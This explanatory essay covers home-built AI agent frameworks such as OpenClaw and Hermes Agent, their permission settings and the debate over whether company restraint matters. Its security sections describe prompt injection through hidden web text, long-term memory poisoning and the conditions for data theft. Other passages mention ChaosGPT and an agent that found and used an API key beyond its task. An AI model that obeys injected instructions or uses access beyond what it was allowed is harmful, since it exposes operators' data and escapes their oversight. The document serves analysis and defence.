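# Hobbyist and open-source developers of AI agents, and whether company restraint still matters

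## What home-built AI agents are, and how they spread from 2023 to 2026

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so it can act towards a goal as well as produce text. The tools may include a web browser, an email account, a folder of files or a computer's command line. The companies that train language models sell their own agents, but since 2023 individuals and volunteer projects have also published free software that turns a company's model into an agent on an ordinary laptop. Such an agent is home-built in the sense that whoever installs it chooses the model, the accounts it can reach and the limits on what it may do. AutoGPT and BabyAGI made the idea famous in spring 2023. The best-known examples now are OpenClaw and Hermes Agent.

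A company may decide that an autonomous product is too risky to sell, or sell it later and with more limits. Home-built agents raise the question of how much that decision improves safety if a stranger can assemble much the same thing from the company's own model and free code. It may change very little, in which case the company has given up sales for no gain in safety. But the stranger may still depend on the company for the model, for the caution trained into it, and for continued access. The answer depends on who supplies each part.

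### Four parties

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from the software developer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The model company supplies the large language model (LLM), usually over the internet and for a fee per use. A framework developer supplies the loop, the tools, the memory and the permission rules.

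The framework is far easier to build than the model. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* (2023) pointed out that AutoGPT and BabyAGI involved no model training; they repeatedly sent requests to existing models. BabyAGI's first version had fewer than 150 lines of code. NanoClaw, a small relative of OpenClaw, has a core of about 4,000 lines, according to a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy quoted in Willison's *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"* (2026). Nobody can train a leading model in a weekend, but one person can write a framework of that size.

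Skill authors are easier to overlook. A skill is an installable folder that teaches an agent a task, and in OpenClaw it pairs a plain-language description with a script. Anyone with a GitHub account can upload one to ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill registry (*VeriGrey*, 2026), and any OpenClaw user can then install it. The second most downloaded skill there lets an agent find and add other skills by itself, so an agent can end up following instructions from an author its owner has never heard of. Pirch and colleagues add that a skill usually describes how to reach a goal rather than fixing a sequence of steps. The model chooses the tools at run time, so the same skill can lead to different actions on different runs.

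The last role is the operator, the person who installs the agent, gives it passwords and files, starts it running, and maintains it. Claw Times (2026) notes that OpenClaw has no central off switch and no way to update every copy at once, so each operator has to install security fixes by hand. A framework developer who discovers a dangerous flaw can publish a fix but can't make operators install it.

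One person may fill several of these roles, and software can fill one of them. Hermes Agent writes a new skill for itself after solving a hard problem, according to Nous Research's launch page for the product, *The agent that grows with you*.

### AutoGPT, BabyAGI and the quiet years

Toran Bruce Richards, the Edinburgh-based founder of a small company that applied video game techniques to other fields, put Auto-GPT on the code-hosting site GitHub on 30 March 2023. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capital investor in Seattle, released BabyAGI on 2 April. He had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wondered whether he could automate the whole company. In *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023), Nakajima described himself as primarily an investor and new to GitHub, and was surprised that other people ran the code.

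Nakajima's original program drew up and reordered lists of tasks but did not carry them out in the world, though other developers soon wrote versions that did. Auto-GPT was about fifty times longer than the original and could browse the web, copy code repositories, post tweets and start other agents. By default it waited for its operator to approve each step. Latent Space judged its "continuous mode", which skipped these approvals, "very likely to go wrong". In Richards's demonstration, the program's only goal was to increase its owner's net worth.

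Auto-GPT passed 100,000 GitHub stars on 21 April, in its first month. It then had more stars than Kubernetes and the Go programming language, both long-established projects. But these agents performed poorly. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, reported that they repeated one task in a loop, or invented a step and got stuck on it, and that they learned nothing from one run to the next. Each pass through the loop also cost money. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that the most immediate danger was a large bill from OpenAI.

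These programs needed a better model, which no hobbyist could supply. Pirch and colleagues credit the later improvement to models that could take in more text at once and use tools more reliably. The idea of having a model operate a browser predates Auto-GPT, and Latent Space traces it to a 2021 demonstration in which GPT-3 bought a pair of AirPods through Chrome. According to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, the first agents to become popular with a large number of professionals were coding agents, above all Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which caught on among software developers during 2025.

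Model companies were already selling agents with access to files and a command line before OpenClaw existed, but those agents worked on software projects within fairly tight boundaries. The hobbyists went further by building an agent that ran all the time on the operator's own machine, with access to the operator's email, calendar and messages.

### OpenClaw and Hermes Agent

OpenClaw began as a weekend project by Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, and at first it was barely an agent. Willison (2026) traced its names through the recorded history of its introductory page. On 24 November 2025 it was Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. On 3 December it became CLAWDIS, a "WhatsApp Gateway for AI Agents", and by 19 December the page described a personal AI assistant. In January 2026 the name changed to Clawdbot. According to the project's own "lore", Anthropic, whose model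 is called Claude, then asked for a different name on trademark grounds. Clawdbot became Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later.

By then the project was famous. Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* that Steinberger took a job at OpenAI in mid-February and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced OpenClaw would pass to a foundation. Many imitators followed, and Karpathy called the whole group "Claws", a new layer on top of agents that adds scheduling and persistence. Among the newcomers, IronClaw aimed for tighter security and Nanobot for a small, readable code base, while Nvidia's NemoClaw runs an existing agent inside a protective shell.

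OpenClaw released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026, nearly seven weeks after its previous release, though the project had shipped 106 releases in 230 days. It credited the update to 933 contributors, 569 of them new. Much of the work went into making installation easier. Setup now begins with whatever is already on the computer: a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, access keys, or a model that runs locally. Somebody who already pays a model company for a chatbot can therefore set up an agent with little extra effort.

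Hermes Agent was released amid the excitement, on 25 February 2026. Its maker, Nous Research, emphasised memory. The agent keeps what it learns about its operator's projects and stores its own skills, and it answers through Telegram, Slack or WhatsApp. Interest picked up in late April and May as successive releases made it easier to use. Ecosyste.ms (2026), an index of open-source projects, recorded 44,612 stars for it on 10 April. By 29 October, Star History's *NousResearch/hermes-agent* (2026) showed 258,400, the nineteenth-highest total on GitHub and an average gain of roughly a thousand stars a day since 10 April.

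### How widely people use them

Nobody knows how many people run a home-built agent. Several numbers circulate in place of an answer, and they measure quite different things.

**Stars.** A star is a bookmark that a GitHub user adds with one click. OpenClaw had 196,000 stars on 15 February 2026, according to Willison (2026), and 247,000 on 2 March, a gain of more than 3,000 a day. Star History's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026) shows 372,800 on 19 May, and GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) gives about 388,000 on 26 August. Trendshift's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026) shows 394,500 on 15 November, with growth down to about 80 a day. Stars mostly measure past attention, because few people remove them. According to a social media post that Trendshift reproduces, AutoGPT still had about 187,000 in October 2026, three and a half years after its surge in popularity.

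Code contributions grew rapidly while public interest was flattening out. OpenClaw 2.0 contained more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), roughly half of all those the project had ever accepted. Trendshift counts another 31,660 in the 61 days to 15 November. On those figures, the project took in about as many changes in two months as in its whole history up to the end of August. Human effort cannot have grown that fast, and a good part of this activity is agents writing code for agent software. The maintainers told GitHub that some contributors ran "automated software factories" which opened hundreds of pull requests at once, and that others copied existing ones to earn a badge for accepted work.

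**Instances on the open internet.** Security firms scan for copies of OpenClaw that outsiders can reach. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) found 21,639 on 31 January. Two weeks later, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported a count of more than 135,000 from the firm SecurityScorecard. In late March, an executive at the security company Cato Networks found almost half a million in a search during a press interview. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies autonomous agents, repeats that figure.

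The higher count deserves suspicion. On 31 March, Censys confirmed only 63,070 live instances. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) compares that number with the earlier claims. The two counts differ eightfold, though they were made within days of each other. The lower one includes only machines that answered a probe and matched OpenClaw's fingerprint, while the higher one comes from a single search in front of a journalist. Neither measures the number of users. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so a scan finds only the agents that operators have exposed, by choice or by mistake. The count can therefore fall because operators have become more careful, even as more people install the software.

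The ClawHub registry counts how often people or their agents download each skill. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the number of skills nearly doubled in 91 days in the first half of 2026, though new listings were already falling from their spring peak by the end of the study period. The top tenth of skills accounted for 46.93 percent of downloads. The paper rightly calls this concentrated, but the other nine-tenths together still accounted for more than half. Download counts do not show whether anyone used a skill, or whether a person rather than an agent chose it.

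The largest number comes from OpenClaw, which said when announcing its foundation in the summer of 2026 that 4.5 million new claws were "being born every week". It did not define a claw. If each were a new person's agent, that pace would add well over 100 million agents in half a year, which is hard to reconcile with anything else on record. The figure may count package downloads, which automated systems repeat constantly.

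**Token use.** Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and model companies usually bill by them. Token use is a closer measure of how much agents do than stars or downloads, but no single party sees the total. An operator can connect Hermes Agent to Nous Research's own portal, to a private server, or to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Each supplier sees only the traffic it handles, and none of them sees the use of a model on the operator's own machine. Token counts also include work that fails. Auto-GPT in 2023, looping on one task, would have had a high count.

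The evidence shows only that there were tens of thousands of exposed OpenClaw instances at the end of March 2026, that an unknown but surely larger number were private, and that few projects have had a comparable following among programmers.

### Where "hobbyist" stops fitting

Nakajima in 2023 was a hobbyist by any standard. The makers of today's two leading frameworks are harder to place.

Nous Research, which describes itself as an AI research company, develops an agent framework and also trains and publishes language models. The framework's code is free, but Nous Research's *The Agent That Grows With You* (2026) lists subscriptions from $20 to $200 a month that include a hosted agent. Like any ordinary business, the company can lose customers and damage its reputation.

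OpenClaw has grown from one man's weekend project into an American non-profit with ten named full-time staff. OpenAI is a major donor and helps pay for model use. Steinberger leads a team inside OpenAI that works on shared improvements, and he still makes the main technical decisions for OpenClaw. Microsoft, Nvidia and Tencent contribute engineering work. But most of the maintainers have day jobs, according to OpenClaw's account of its security work. Some of the accepted changes come from people who had never programmed before and had an agent write the code.

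"Hobbyist" still fairly describes many of the people who build these frameworks, and the smaller projects that followed OpenClaw. For the two leading projects, the word fits the terms of publication better than it fits the publishers. Both release their code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy it, remove its safeguards and run the result.

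## How a model is turned into an agent that runs a computer

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file or send an email. An agent framework gets around this by describing some tools to the model and scanning the model's output for a request to use one. It then runs the tool and hands the result back to the model as more text. In outline, the program looks like this:

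```
context = instructions + memory + list of tools + goal

repeat, up to a maximum number of steps:
    reply = model(context)
    add reply to context
    if reply requests a tool:
        (optional) ask the operator for approval
        result = run the tool
        add result to context
    otherwise:
        send reply to the operator and stop
```

Pirch and colleagues describe OpenClaw and its relatives in sixteen lines of pseudocode. The pseudocode puts a second loop around the one just described. This outer loop runs forever, waiting for a message, a signal from another program or a timer, and each of these events starts the inner loop.

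The model keeps nothing between calls, so the framework sends it the whole context every time, including the results of earlier steps. The model also doesn't operate the computer directly. Ordinary software reads its requests and carries them out, and that software can refuse a request or ask a person for approval first. In the outline above, the approval check is one optional line. A developer can delete that line without changing the model, but then nobody will see an action before it happens.

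### BabyAGI's task list and Auto-GPT's menu

BabyAGI built its loop around a to-do list. Latent Space describes four "agents" inside it, though each was little more than a separate request to a model with its own instructions. Suppose the goal is the one Nakajima used, to start and grow a mobile AI startup. The execution agent takes the first task on the list, which might be to name some competitors, and prompts the model to do it. The context agent looks up earlier results relevant to that task. The task creation agent sends the answer back to the model to get further tasks. The prioritisation agent puts the longer list in order, and the cycle starts again. Each finished task can lead to new ones, so the list has no natural end.

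Auto-GPT gave the model a list of commands and let it pick the next one. In continuous mode, it ran commands without the operator's approval, either for a set number of steps or indefinitely. Skipping approval is a tiny change to the code, but it matters a good deal when the program starts to go wrong. An operator who has to approve the same web search for a third time will probably stop the program, whereas in continuous mode the program runs the search again, which costs more money.

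### Why long tasks failed

This kind of repetition was the most common complaint about the 2023 agents, and the loop helps to explain it. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a task exceeds that limit, the framework has to drop or summarise earlier results. The model may then be given the same goal and the same open question as ten steps before, so choosing the same search again is reasonable given the text it has. Latent Space also quotes Karpathy as saying that the models were unaware of limits like this one. Planning was weak too. "Sparks of AGI", an early study of GPT-4 that Latent Space cites, listed it as a notable failing.

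Small errors also compound. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and all *n* steps must succeed, the whole task succeeds with probability *p* to the power *n*. At 95 percent per step, a 20-step task succeeds only about 36 percent of the time.

| Reliability of each step | 20-step task succeeds | 100-step task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 61% |
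| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time has an even chance of completing about 13 steps in a row. At 99.5 percent, that rises to about 138 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task roughly ten times as long, so a modest improvement in the model can make an impractical agent useful without any change to the loop around it.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and can't be repaired, but neither assumption is quite right. An agent that makes a mistake on 5 percent of its steps, but notices and fixes nine in ten of them, does about as well as one that is 99.5 percent reliable. Programming suits agents partly because broken code often produces an error message that the model can read on its next step. An email to the wrong person produces no such message, and the agent can't unsend it. Errors can also lead to more errors,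 because a false result stays in the context and later steps build on it.

Hobbyists can improve a framework by adding retries and checks, but the larger gains came with better models. Every framework that could connect to those models benefited.

### The parts of OpenClaw

OpenClaw puts the same loop inside a program called the gateway, which runs continuously on the operator's computer or a rented server. The gateway connects the agent to messaging channels such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, so the operator can give it instructions from a phone. According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, on most channels a stranger who messages the agent gets a pairing code, and the gateway ignores the message until the operator approves the sender.

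Timers also start the agent. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* says that setup creates a job named "Proactive check", which by default runs every 30 minutes when the agent is idle. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the standard instructions for a new agent, suggests using these checks to look for urgent unread email, upcoming calendar events and mentions on social media. The agent can also create jobs itself, and these continue after the conversation that prompted them ends. A check every half hour comes to 48 a day. If 99.5 percent of them went well, one would still go wrong about every four days, quite possibly while the operator was asleep.

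A few core tools let the agent read, write and edit files and run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Shell commands matter most because they can start almost any program on the machine. Skills describe how to use such programs for a particular purpose. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, skills in the agent's own folder take priority over others with the same name, so a skill that the agent writes there can override one that came with the software.

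Three plain text files account for much of the difference between agents. SOUL.md holds the agent's persona, tone and boundaries. AGENTS.md holds its operating instructions, and OpenClaw loads both files in every session. MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions. It should be loaded only in private conversations with the operator, because the agent might reveal its contents in a group chat. Hermes Agent uses a similar set of files. According to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, a memory that Hermes Agent saves becomes part of the model's instructions from the next session onward.

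The agent can edit these files as well as read them. OpenClaw instructs it to update AGENTS.md or the relevant skill when it has "learned a lesson", so after some months an agent may be following rules its operator has never read. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a website by the research group Bau Lab about agents it runs, reports that the agents built themselves email systems and browser automation when given a workspace. The agents apparently built the website too, so it is better evidence of what they attempt than of how well their attempts work.

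### Written rules and enforced permissions

If AGENTS.md tells the model not to delete files, the model will usually comply, but no other part of the program prevents it from deleting them. Pirch and colleagues stress that these files guide the model without enforcing anything, and that text added to the context later can override them. They compare an agent to an operating system in which the model is an untrusted user and the framework is the kernel, the core program that decides what each user may do. On that view, security rules belong in the framework.

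OpenClaw does have rules of this kind. For shell commands on the operator's own machine, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* sets out five modes:

| Mode | What happens when the agent requests a command |
|---|---|
| Deny | OpenClaw blocks it |
| Allowlist | OpenClaw runs it only if it is on the operator's list |
| Ask | OpenClaw runs listed commands and asks the operator about any other |
| Auto | OpenClaw runs listed commands; a reviewer allows or refuses the others, or passes them to a person |
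| Full | OpenClaw runs it without the usual approval prompt |

The sandbox is off unless the operator turns it on. Outside it, the default setting is "full", with prompts off. OpenClaw calls this "YOLO mode" ("you only live once") in its documentation. In an earlier, longer security guide, OpenClaw defended the default for a single trusted operator as "intentional UX [user experience design], not a vulnerability by itself".

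In stricter modes, when an operator chooses to always allow a command, OpenClaw ties that approval to the exact command and the folder in which the agent ran it. A ready-made "cautious" setting asks a person about anything not already on the list. An operator can switch on these checks in a minute or so.

### One request, from message to action

Suppose an operator using the default settings asks the agent over WhatsApp to tidy their inbox and answer anything urgent. The agent has already learned from a skill how to reach the email account through a command-line program.

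The gateway first checks the sender, and the message passes because the operator's number is on the approved list. This check only limits who may give orders; it doesn't assess whether an order is wise. OpenClaw could reply with a plan and wait for approval, but the default set-up doesn't require it.

OpenClaw then combines the instruction files, the memory, the skill descriptions and the new message into the context and sends it to the model. The model usually runs on a company's servers, so the emails are sent there too as the agent reads them. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, warns that users may not know what data their agent will access or disclose. A person could choose at this step which messages may leave the machine, but with the default settings OpenClaw sends them without requesting approval.

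The model's first reply requests a command that lists unread mail. OpenClaw checks that the request has the right format, but this doesn't catch foolish commands. In ask mode, OpenClaw would now prompt the operator before running an unlisted command. In full mode, the command runs without a prompt, and the text of the emails enters the model's context.

The agent then reaches 400 old newsletters. Under the standard AGENTS.md, it must confirm destructive or irreversible actions "the user didn't ask for", so the model has to decide whether a request to tidy the inbox included deleting them. If it decides that it did, the instructions give it no reason to check. An earlier OpenClaw version was stricter. It barred the agent from running destructive commands without asking and added "When in doubt, ask." The current template contains neither sentence, though its instructions still favor moving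 files to the trash over deleting them permanently.

One email looks urgent, so the agent writes a reply. The template lists sending emails on the user's behalf under "Do freely", provided the user asked for it, and this user asked for urgent messages to be answered. So the agent sends the reply under the operator's name instead of showing the operator a draft first.

The operator may type a correction while the agent is working. In one common queue setting, OpenClaw delivers a new message only after the agent has finished the tool calls in its current turn. If the model has just requested a batch of deletions, the correction arrives after they are done. OpenClaw has a separate stop command, but the operator has to know about it and be looking at the phone.

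When it finishes, the agent reports that the inbox is tidy. Depending on the settings, the operator may see only that report and not the commands the agent ran. The agent may also write in its files that the operator dislikes newsletters, and that note will affect what it does next week.

The model might still have stopped to ask at several of these points, because of its training or its reading of AGENTS.md. Many models would check before deleting 400 emails. But with these settings, the operator is relying on the model's judgement.

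### Why operators leave the permissions open

People install OpenClaw largely because it acts without asking, so carelessness does not explain all of this. Willison, who had not dared to install it himself, wrote that the value people were getting by "throwing caution to the wind" was hard to ignore. One owner's agent bought him a car after negotiating with several dealers by email. Another agent received a voice message in a format it could not read. It converted the file with a program already on the machine, found an access key for OpenAI, and used the key to have the recording transcribed.

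The second case shows why it is hard to restrict the agent's permissions. No developer had to build a transcription feature for that message, because the agent could run any program and read the file where the key was stored. A careful administrator would have blocked both, and the agent would then have replied that it could not play the recording. Operators want help with tasks nobody foresaw, and it is difficult to list the safe commands for those.

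By default, OpenClaw refuses to run a command that needs a person's approval if nobody can be reached. The rule is sensible, but it means an agent in ask mode can get very little done overnight. The half-hourly checks and the negotiations with car dealers are useful because the operator is doing something else at the time.

Some owners compromise by buying a separate computer for the agent, often a Mac Mini, so that it cannot wreck their main one. Willison observed that they still connect it to their private email. The second computer protects the files on the first, but not the accounts that the agent can reach from either. In a post on the project's security plans, OpenClaw's developers accept that concern about this much power is fair.

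### How prompt injection works

Trouble can come from an agent's own mistakes or from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read. The model then follows them as if they came from the operator.

The weakness follows from the loop, because all the information about the task reaches the model in one context, where the operator's request sits beside emails from strangers. The model has to infer from the wording and surroundings which parts are instructions and which are material to work on. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they studied mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way. Operating systems avoid the equivalent problem by keeping each program's memory separate, but language models have no such partition.

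*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise a web page that contains hidden text telling it to disclose what is in its context. If the model treats that text as part of its task, the request for a summary no longer determines what it does next. This attack can work even if strangers can't message the agent, because it still reads what they have put on websites and in attachments.

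OpenClaw marks outside text as untrusted before passing it to the model. It also removes codes that some self-hosted models could mistake for a change of speaker. Both measures help, but neither reliably blocks attacks, since the marks are text that the model has to interpret correctly. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* page says newer models resist prompt injection much better than older ones, but attackers who adapt their methods still succeed.

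The damage a prompt injection can do depends on what else the agent can reach. To steal information, an attacker needs an agent that has access to private data, reads outside text that can carry the attacker's instructions, and can send data out. Without private data, the agent has little to leak. If it reads only what its owner writes, the attacker cannot give it instructions, and if it cannot send anything, the attacker never receives the data. Each ability alone is harmless enough that an operator might grant it without much thought.

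Even an agent that only tidies an inbox is exposed to all three, because an email account contains private correspondence, accepts text from anyone, and can send messages. Shell access adds to the risk, because an injected instruction can then do harm without sending anything, for instance by deleting files.

For incoming Gmail, OpenClaw recommends splitting the work between two agents. The first has few or no tools, reads the untrusted mail, and passes a summary to the second, which has the tools but never sees the original. Giving each email its own conversation does not remove the agent's permissions, and OpenClaw's agents can message one another by default, so the operator must also restrict those messages. Even then, a planted instruction might survive into the summary.

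Wang and colleagues describe injection attacks that write a rule into the agent's long-term memory, where it keeps affecting later tasks after the original web page or email is gone. The operator may find the agent behaving oddly weeks later, with nothing in the current conversation to explain it.

### Confirmations in a commercial agent

Commercial agents run on the same loop and are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Pirch and colleagues left coding assistants such as Claude Code out of their study because those assistants have more tightly controlled environments, tools and permissions. Coding agents also have much less reason to read and answer email from strangers.

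By default, Claude Code also asks for permission before some actions, but a setting bypasses these requests. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a kit for building Claude Code's loop into other software. Developers who use the kit choose the tools and set the permissions and spending limits themselves.

OpenClaw can use Claude Code as its engine. It starts Claude Code in its default mode, so Claude Code still requests permission to run commands, but OpenClaw's own policy determines the answer. If the operator has left that policy on "full", Anthropic's confirmation step still runs, but a configuration setting approves the commands rather than a person. If the policy is strict, OpenClaw still blocks commands or asks for approval, even if the operator has set Claude Code to bypass its own checks.

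## The case that individuals undo company restraint

Some people conclude from cases like OpenClaw's handling of Claude Code that company restraint achieves very little. A company can decide not to sell an agent that acts unsupervised, but it can't stop its customers from building one around its model, and with enough customers, somebody will. The argument dates back to Auto-GPT, when agents were weak and the people making it were worried about later models.

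### Two reactions to Auto-GPT

Richards published Auto-GPT sixteen days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Until then, one could hope that even a far more capable language model would only answer questions. It might explain how to build a safe fusion plant, for example, without trying to get one built. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this hope "Plan A" in *On AutoGPT*. He was unsure that it was technically feasible, and it also required people not to wrap code around the model and turn it into an agent. He wrote that it "didn't go great" once people had the chance to refrain.

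The operator of ChaosGPT, a copy of Auto-GPT, told it to destroy humanity and cause chaos. Mowshowitz took this as proof that no matter how stupid an instruction seems, somebody will try it almost at once and deliberately make it worse. He also worried that sincere users might ask an agent to end world hunger and it would find a drastic way to do so. *Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same lesson to theories in which AI develops goals by accident, arguing that "humans will make it into [an agent] first".

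Seth Herd's *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, also from spring 2023, is the more frightened of the two reactions. Herd had expected somebody to build such programs, but not in about three days. He wrote that ChaosGPT was "too stupid to get very far", but that better models and wrappers would improve it. He foresaw that anyone would be able to start an agent and have it run their social media or try to kill everyone. Because he thought attack was easier than defence, he concluded that the world would eventually need very strong global monitoring, "including breaking all encryption". Few readers will want to accept that conclusion, but it is consistent with his reasoning, because if voluntary restraint fails when there are too many people to restrain, the remaining remedies have to reach all of them.

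Mowshowitz gave nearly the opposite advice. Because people were certain to turn models into agents, he wanted them to do it immediately, while the models were weak. Otherwise there would be an "agent overhang", in which models kept improving but nobody turned them into agents, until somebody did and a highly capable agent appeared without warning. On this view, the hobbyists of 2023 were doing a service, because their failures would be small and other people could learn from them.

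More than a year and a half later, Herd was "not sure" whether these agents had changed the field. Progress had been slower than he expected. Models turned out to need special training before they could reason well step by step, and agents struggled to read web pages until models could process images. He still thought agents built on language models were likely to be the first truly dangerous AI systems. But he had become more hopeful about controlling them, because companies train the underlying models to follow instructions as people intend them.

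Both obstacles he named were in the model, and it was mostly the companies that removed them. In 2023 he had expected hobbyists' wrappers to add a great deal to what a model could do, but his own explanation of the delay suggests they added less.

### Putting a predictor in a loop

Work on Plan A continued after 2023. Its most developed version is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as a safer alternative to the agents that companies are racing to build. It consists of a world model, which generates theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. The system has no goals, keeps no memory between questions, and outputs only a probability.

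The proposal concedes that none of this stops somebody else from putting the predictor in a loop. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answer with ordinary software, and include the result in the next question. OpenClaw runs the same loop with a language model in place of the predictor. The predictor has no memory, but the framework can supply the history, as it already does for a language model. A framework could also take candidate actions from a cheap language model and use the predictor only to pick the one most likely to succeed.

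The proposal's technical answer is a guardrail, in which a second copy of Scientist AI estimates the chance that a question or its answer will lead to harm. If that chance is above a set limit, the system withholds the answer. The guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it watches, or the system could get around it. Bengio and colleagues also propose securing access to the system, and they stress that technical measures alone cannot deal with these risks and that legislation and international treaties are also needed.

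Whether the guardrail works against hobbyists depends on where it runs. OpenClaw's approval check runs on the operator's machine, where the operator can switch it off. If the guardrail ran on the developer's servers, a hobbyist could still write any loop, but each question would have to pass a check that the hobbyist could not edit. This would address the wrapping problem for as long as the developer kept the predictor on its own servers. It would fail if anyone could download the predictor and run it without the guardrail. It could also fail if an operator split a harmful plan into questions that each look innocent, unless the guardrail considered them together.

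A later mathematical treatment leaves the gap open. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, proved a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm even behind its guardrail:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among candidates that come equally close to the training target, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. The argument for a small *C* is that training never rewards the predictor for what happens in the world after it answers, so nothing steers training towards the dangerous candidates. But the theorem concerns danger that arises inside the predictor. The paper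 excludes deliberate misuse of an honest predictor and the safety of agents that others build on top of one, so the calculation does not cover a hobbyist who runs a predictor in a loop to pursue a harmful goal.

The same predictor could make home-built agents safer, but only if the framework developer adds it and the operator leaves it on. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Before the agent acts, the predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new vulnerability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which cites OpenClaw as a source of security and alignment concerns, makes the general point that the prompts, tools and environment around a safe model need safe design too. In a home-built agent, people other than the model's developer control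 those parts.

### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose that any one of *N* people can cause a certain disaster, that each has the same chance *p* of causing it, and that their chances are independent. The disaster is avoided only if every one of them avoids it, which has probability (1 − *p*) to the power *N*. The chance of disaster is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each of 1,000 hobbyists had a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster and each of ten firms had a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one disaster would be 9.6 percent from the firms alone and 67 percent from everybody together. The individual chances are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. If perfect restraint made the firms completely safe, the total would fall only to 63 percent, even though each firm had been ten times as dangerous as each hobbyist.

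Very small individual risks matter when the group is large. If each of *N* members has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster reaches one half when *N* times *p* is about 0.7. For a group the size of the 63,070 live OpenClaw instances that Censys confirmed in March 2026, a risk of one in 91,000 per instance would bring the chance to one half.

It helps to split *p* into the chance that somebody tries something dangerous, or stumbles into it, and the chance that the attempt succeeds. ChaosGPT is good evidence that some people will try. It is no evidence that they can succeed, because it failed completely. The gloomy result depends heavily on that second chance, as a few other values for the hobbyists show:

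| Risk per hobbyist | Chance of disaster with no restraint | Chance if all ten firms are perfectly safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 67% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 18% | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 10.5% | 1.0% |

The bottom row still has a thousand hobbyists and only ten firms, but restraint by the firms removes nine-tenths of the danger, so a large number of hobbyists does not settle the argument by itself.

### The unilateralist's curse

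Hobbyists could undo company restraint even if they were all careful and well-meaning. In a 2016 paper, the Oxford researchers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg showed how a group of such people can do harm, a problem they called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people could each take an action that affects everybody, and each decides by their own honest estimate of whether it would do good. The action happens if even one of them judges it worthwhile, so the most optimistic member in effect decides for the whole group. If the action is harmful, that member has probably also made the largest mistake.

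Suppose that publishing a certain agent framework would do more harm than good, and that each developer able to publish it has a 2.3 percent chance of wrongly believing it would do more good. A lone developer will probably hold back. With ten developers who judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 21 percent, and with a hundred it is 90 percent, even though each developer is just as careful. If the hundred pooled their estimates before acting, they would almost certainly decide against publishing.

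Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed that people in this position should give weight to what the others would decide, even if their own estimate favours going ahead. A company that holds back a product because most experts think it dangerous is already doing something like this. Its caution is wasted if one outsider, who may never have heard the company's reasons, goes ahead. The outsider can't easily correct the mistake either, because other people can keep copying code published under a licence like OpenClaw's even if its author has second thoughts.

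The curse applies only if the action is harmful. If publishing would do good and most people are too timid to do it, the optimist who publishes anyway corrects the group's mistake. Mowshowitz thought this was roughly the situation in 2023, when agents were weak and the world could learn from their failures. Anyone who invokes the curse against hobbyists therefore also has to show that what the hobbyists publish is dangerous, and show it again as the models change.

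### Where the argument is weakest

Many hobbyists connect the same few models to the same few frameworks, so their risks are less independent than the formula assumes. In the extreme case, a disaster requires a step that the model will either carry out for everyone or refuse for everyone. The thousand hobbyists then pose no more risk than one, and their combined risk drops from 63 percent to 0.1 percent. Real agents fall somewhere in between, because operators differ in their goals and in the permissions they grant. But one flaw in a popular framework can also expose all its operators at once.

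Capability is a more serious difficulty, and it makes restraint over models far harder for individuals to undo than restraint over products. The formula allows for different levels of risk, but the conclusion that firms hardly matter holds only if hobbyists' agents are fairly close to theirs in capability. That is plausible when a company sells a powerful model but declines to sell an unsupervised agent, because the hobbyist then has the same model as the company's own product team and needs to add only the loop. It is much less plausible when the company withholds the model itself. Unless an equally capable open-weight model is available, hobbyists are then left with whatever the companies have already released.

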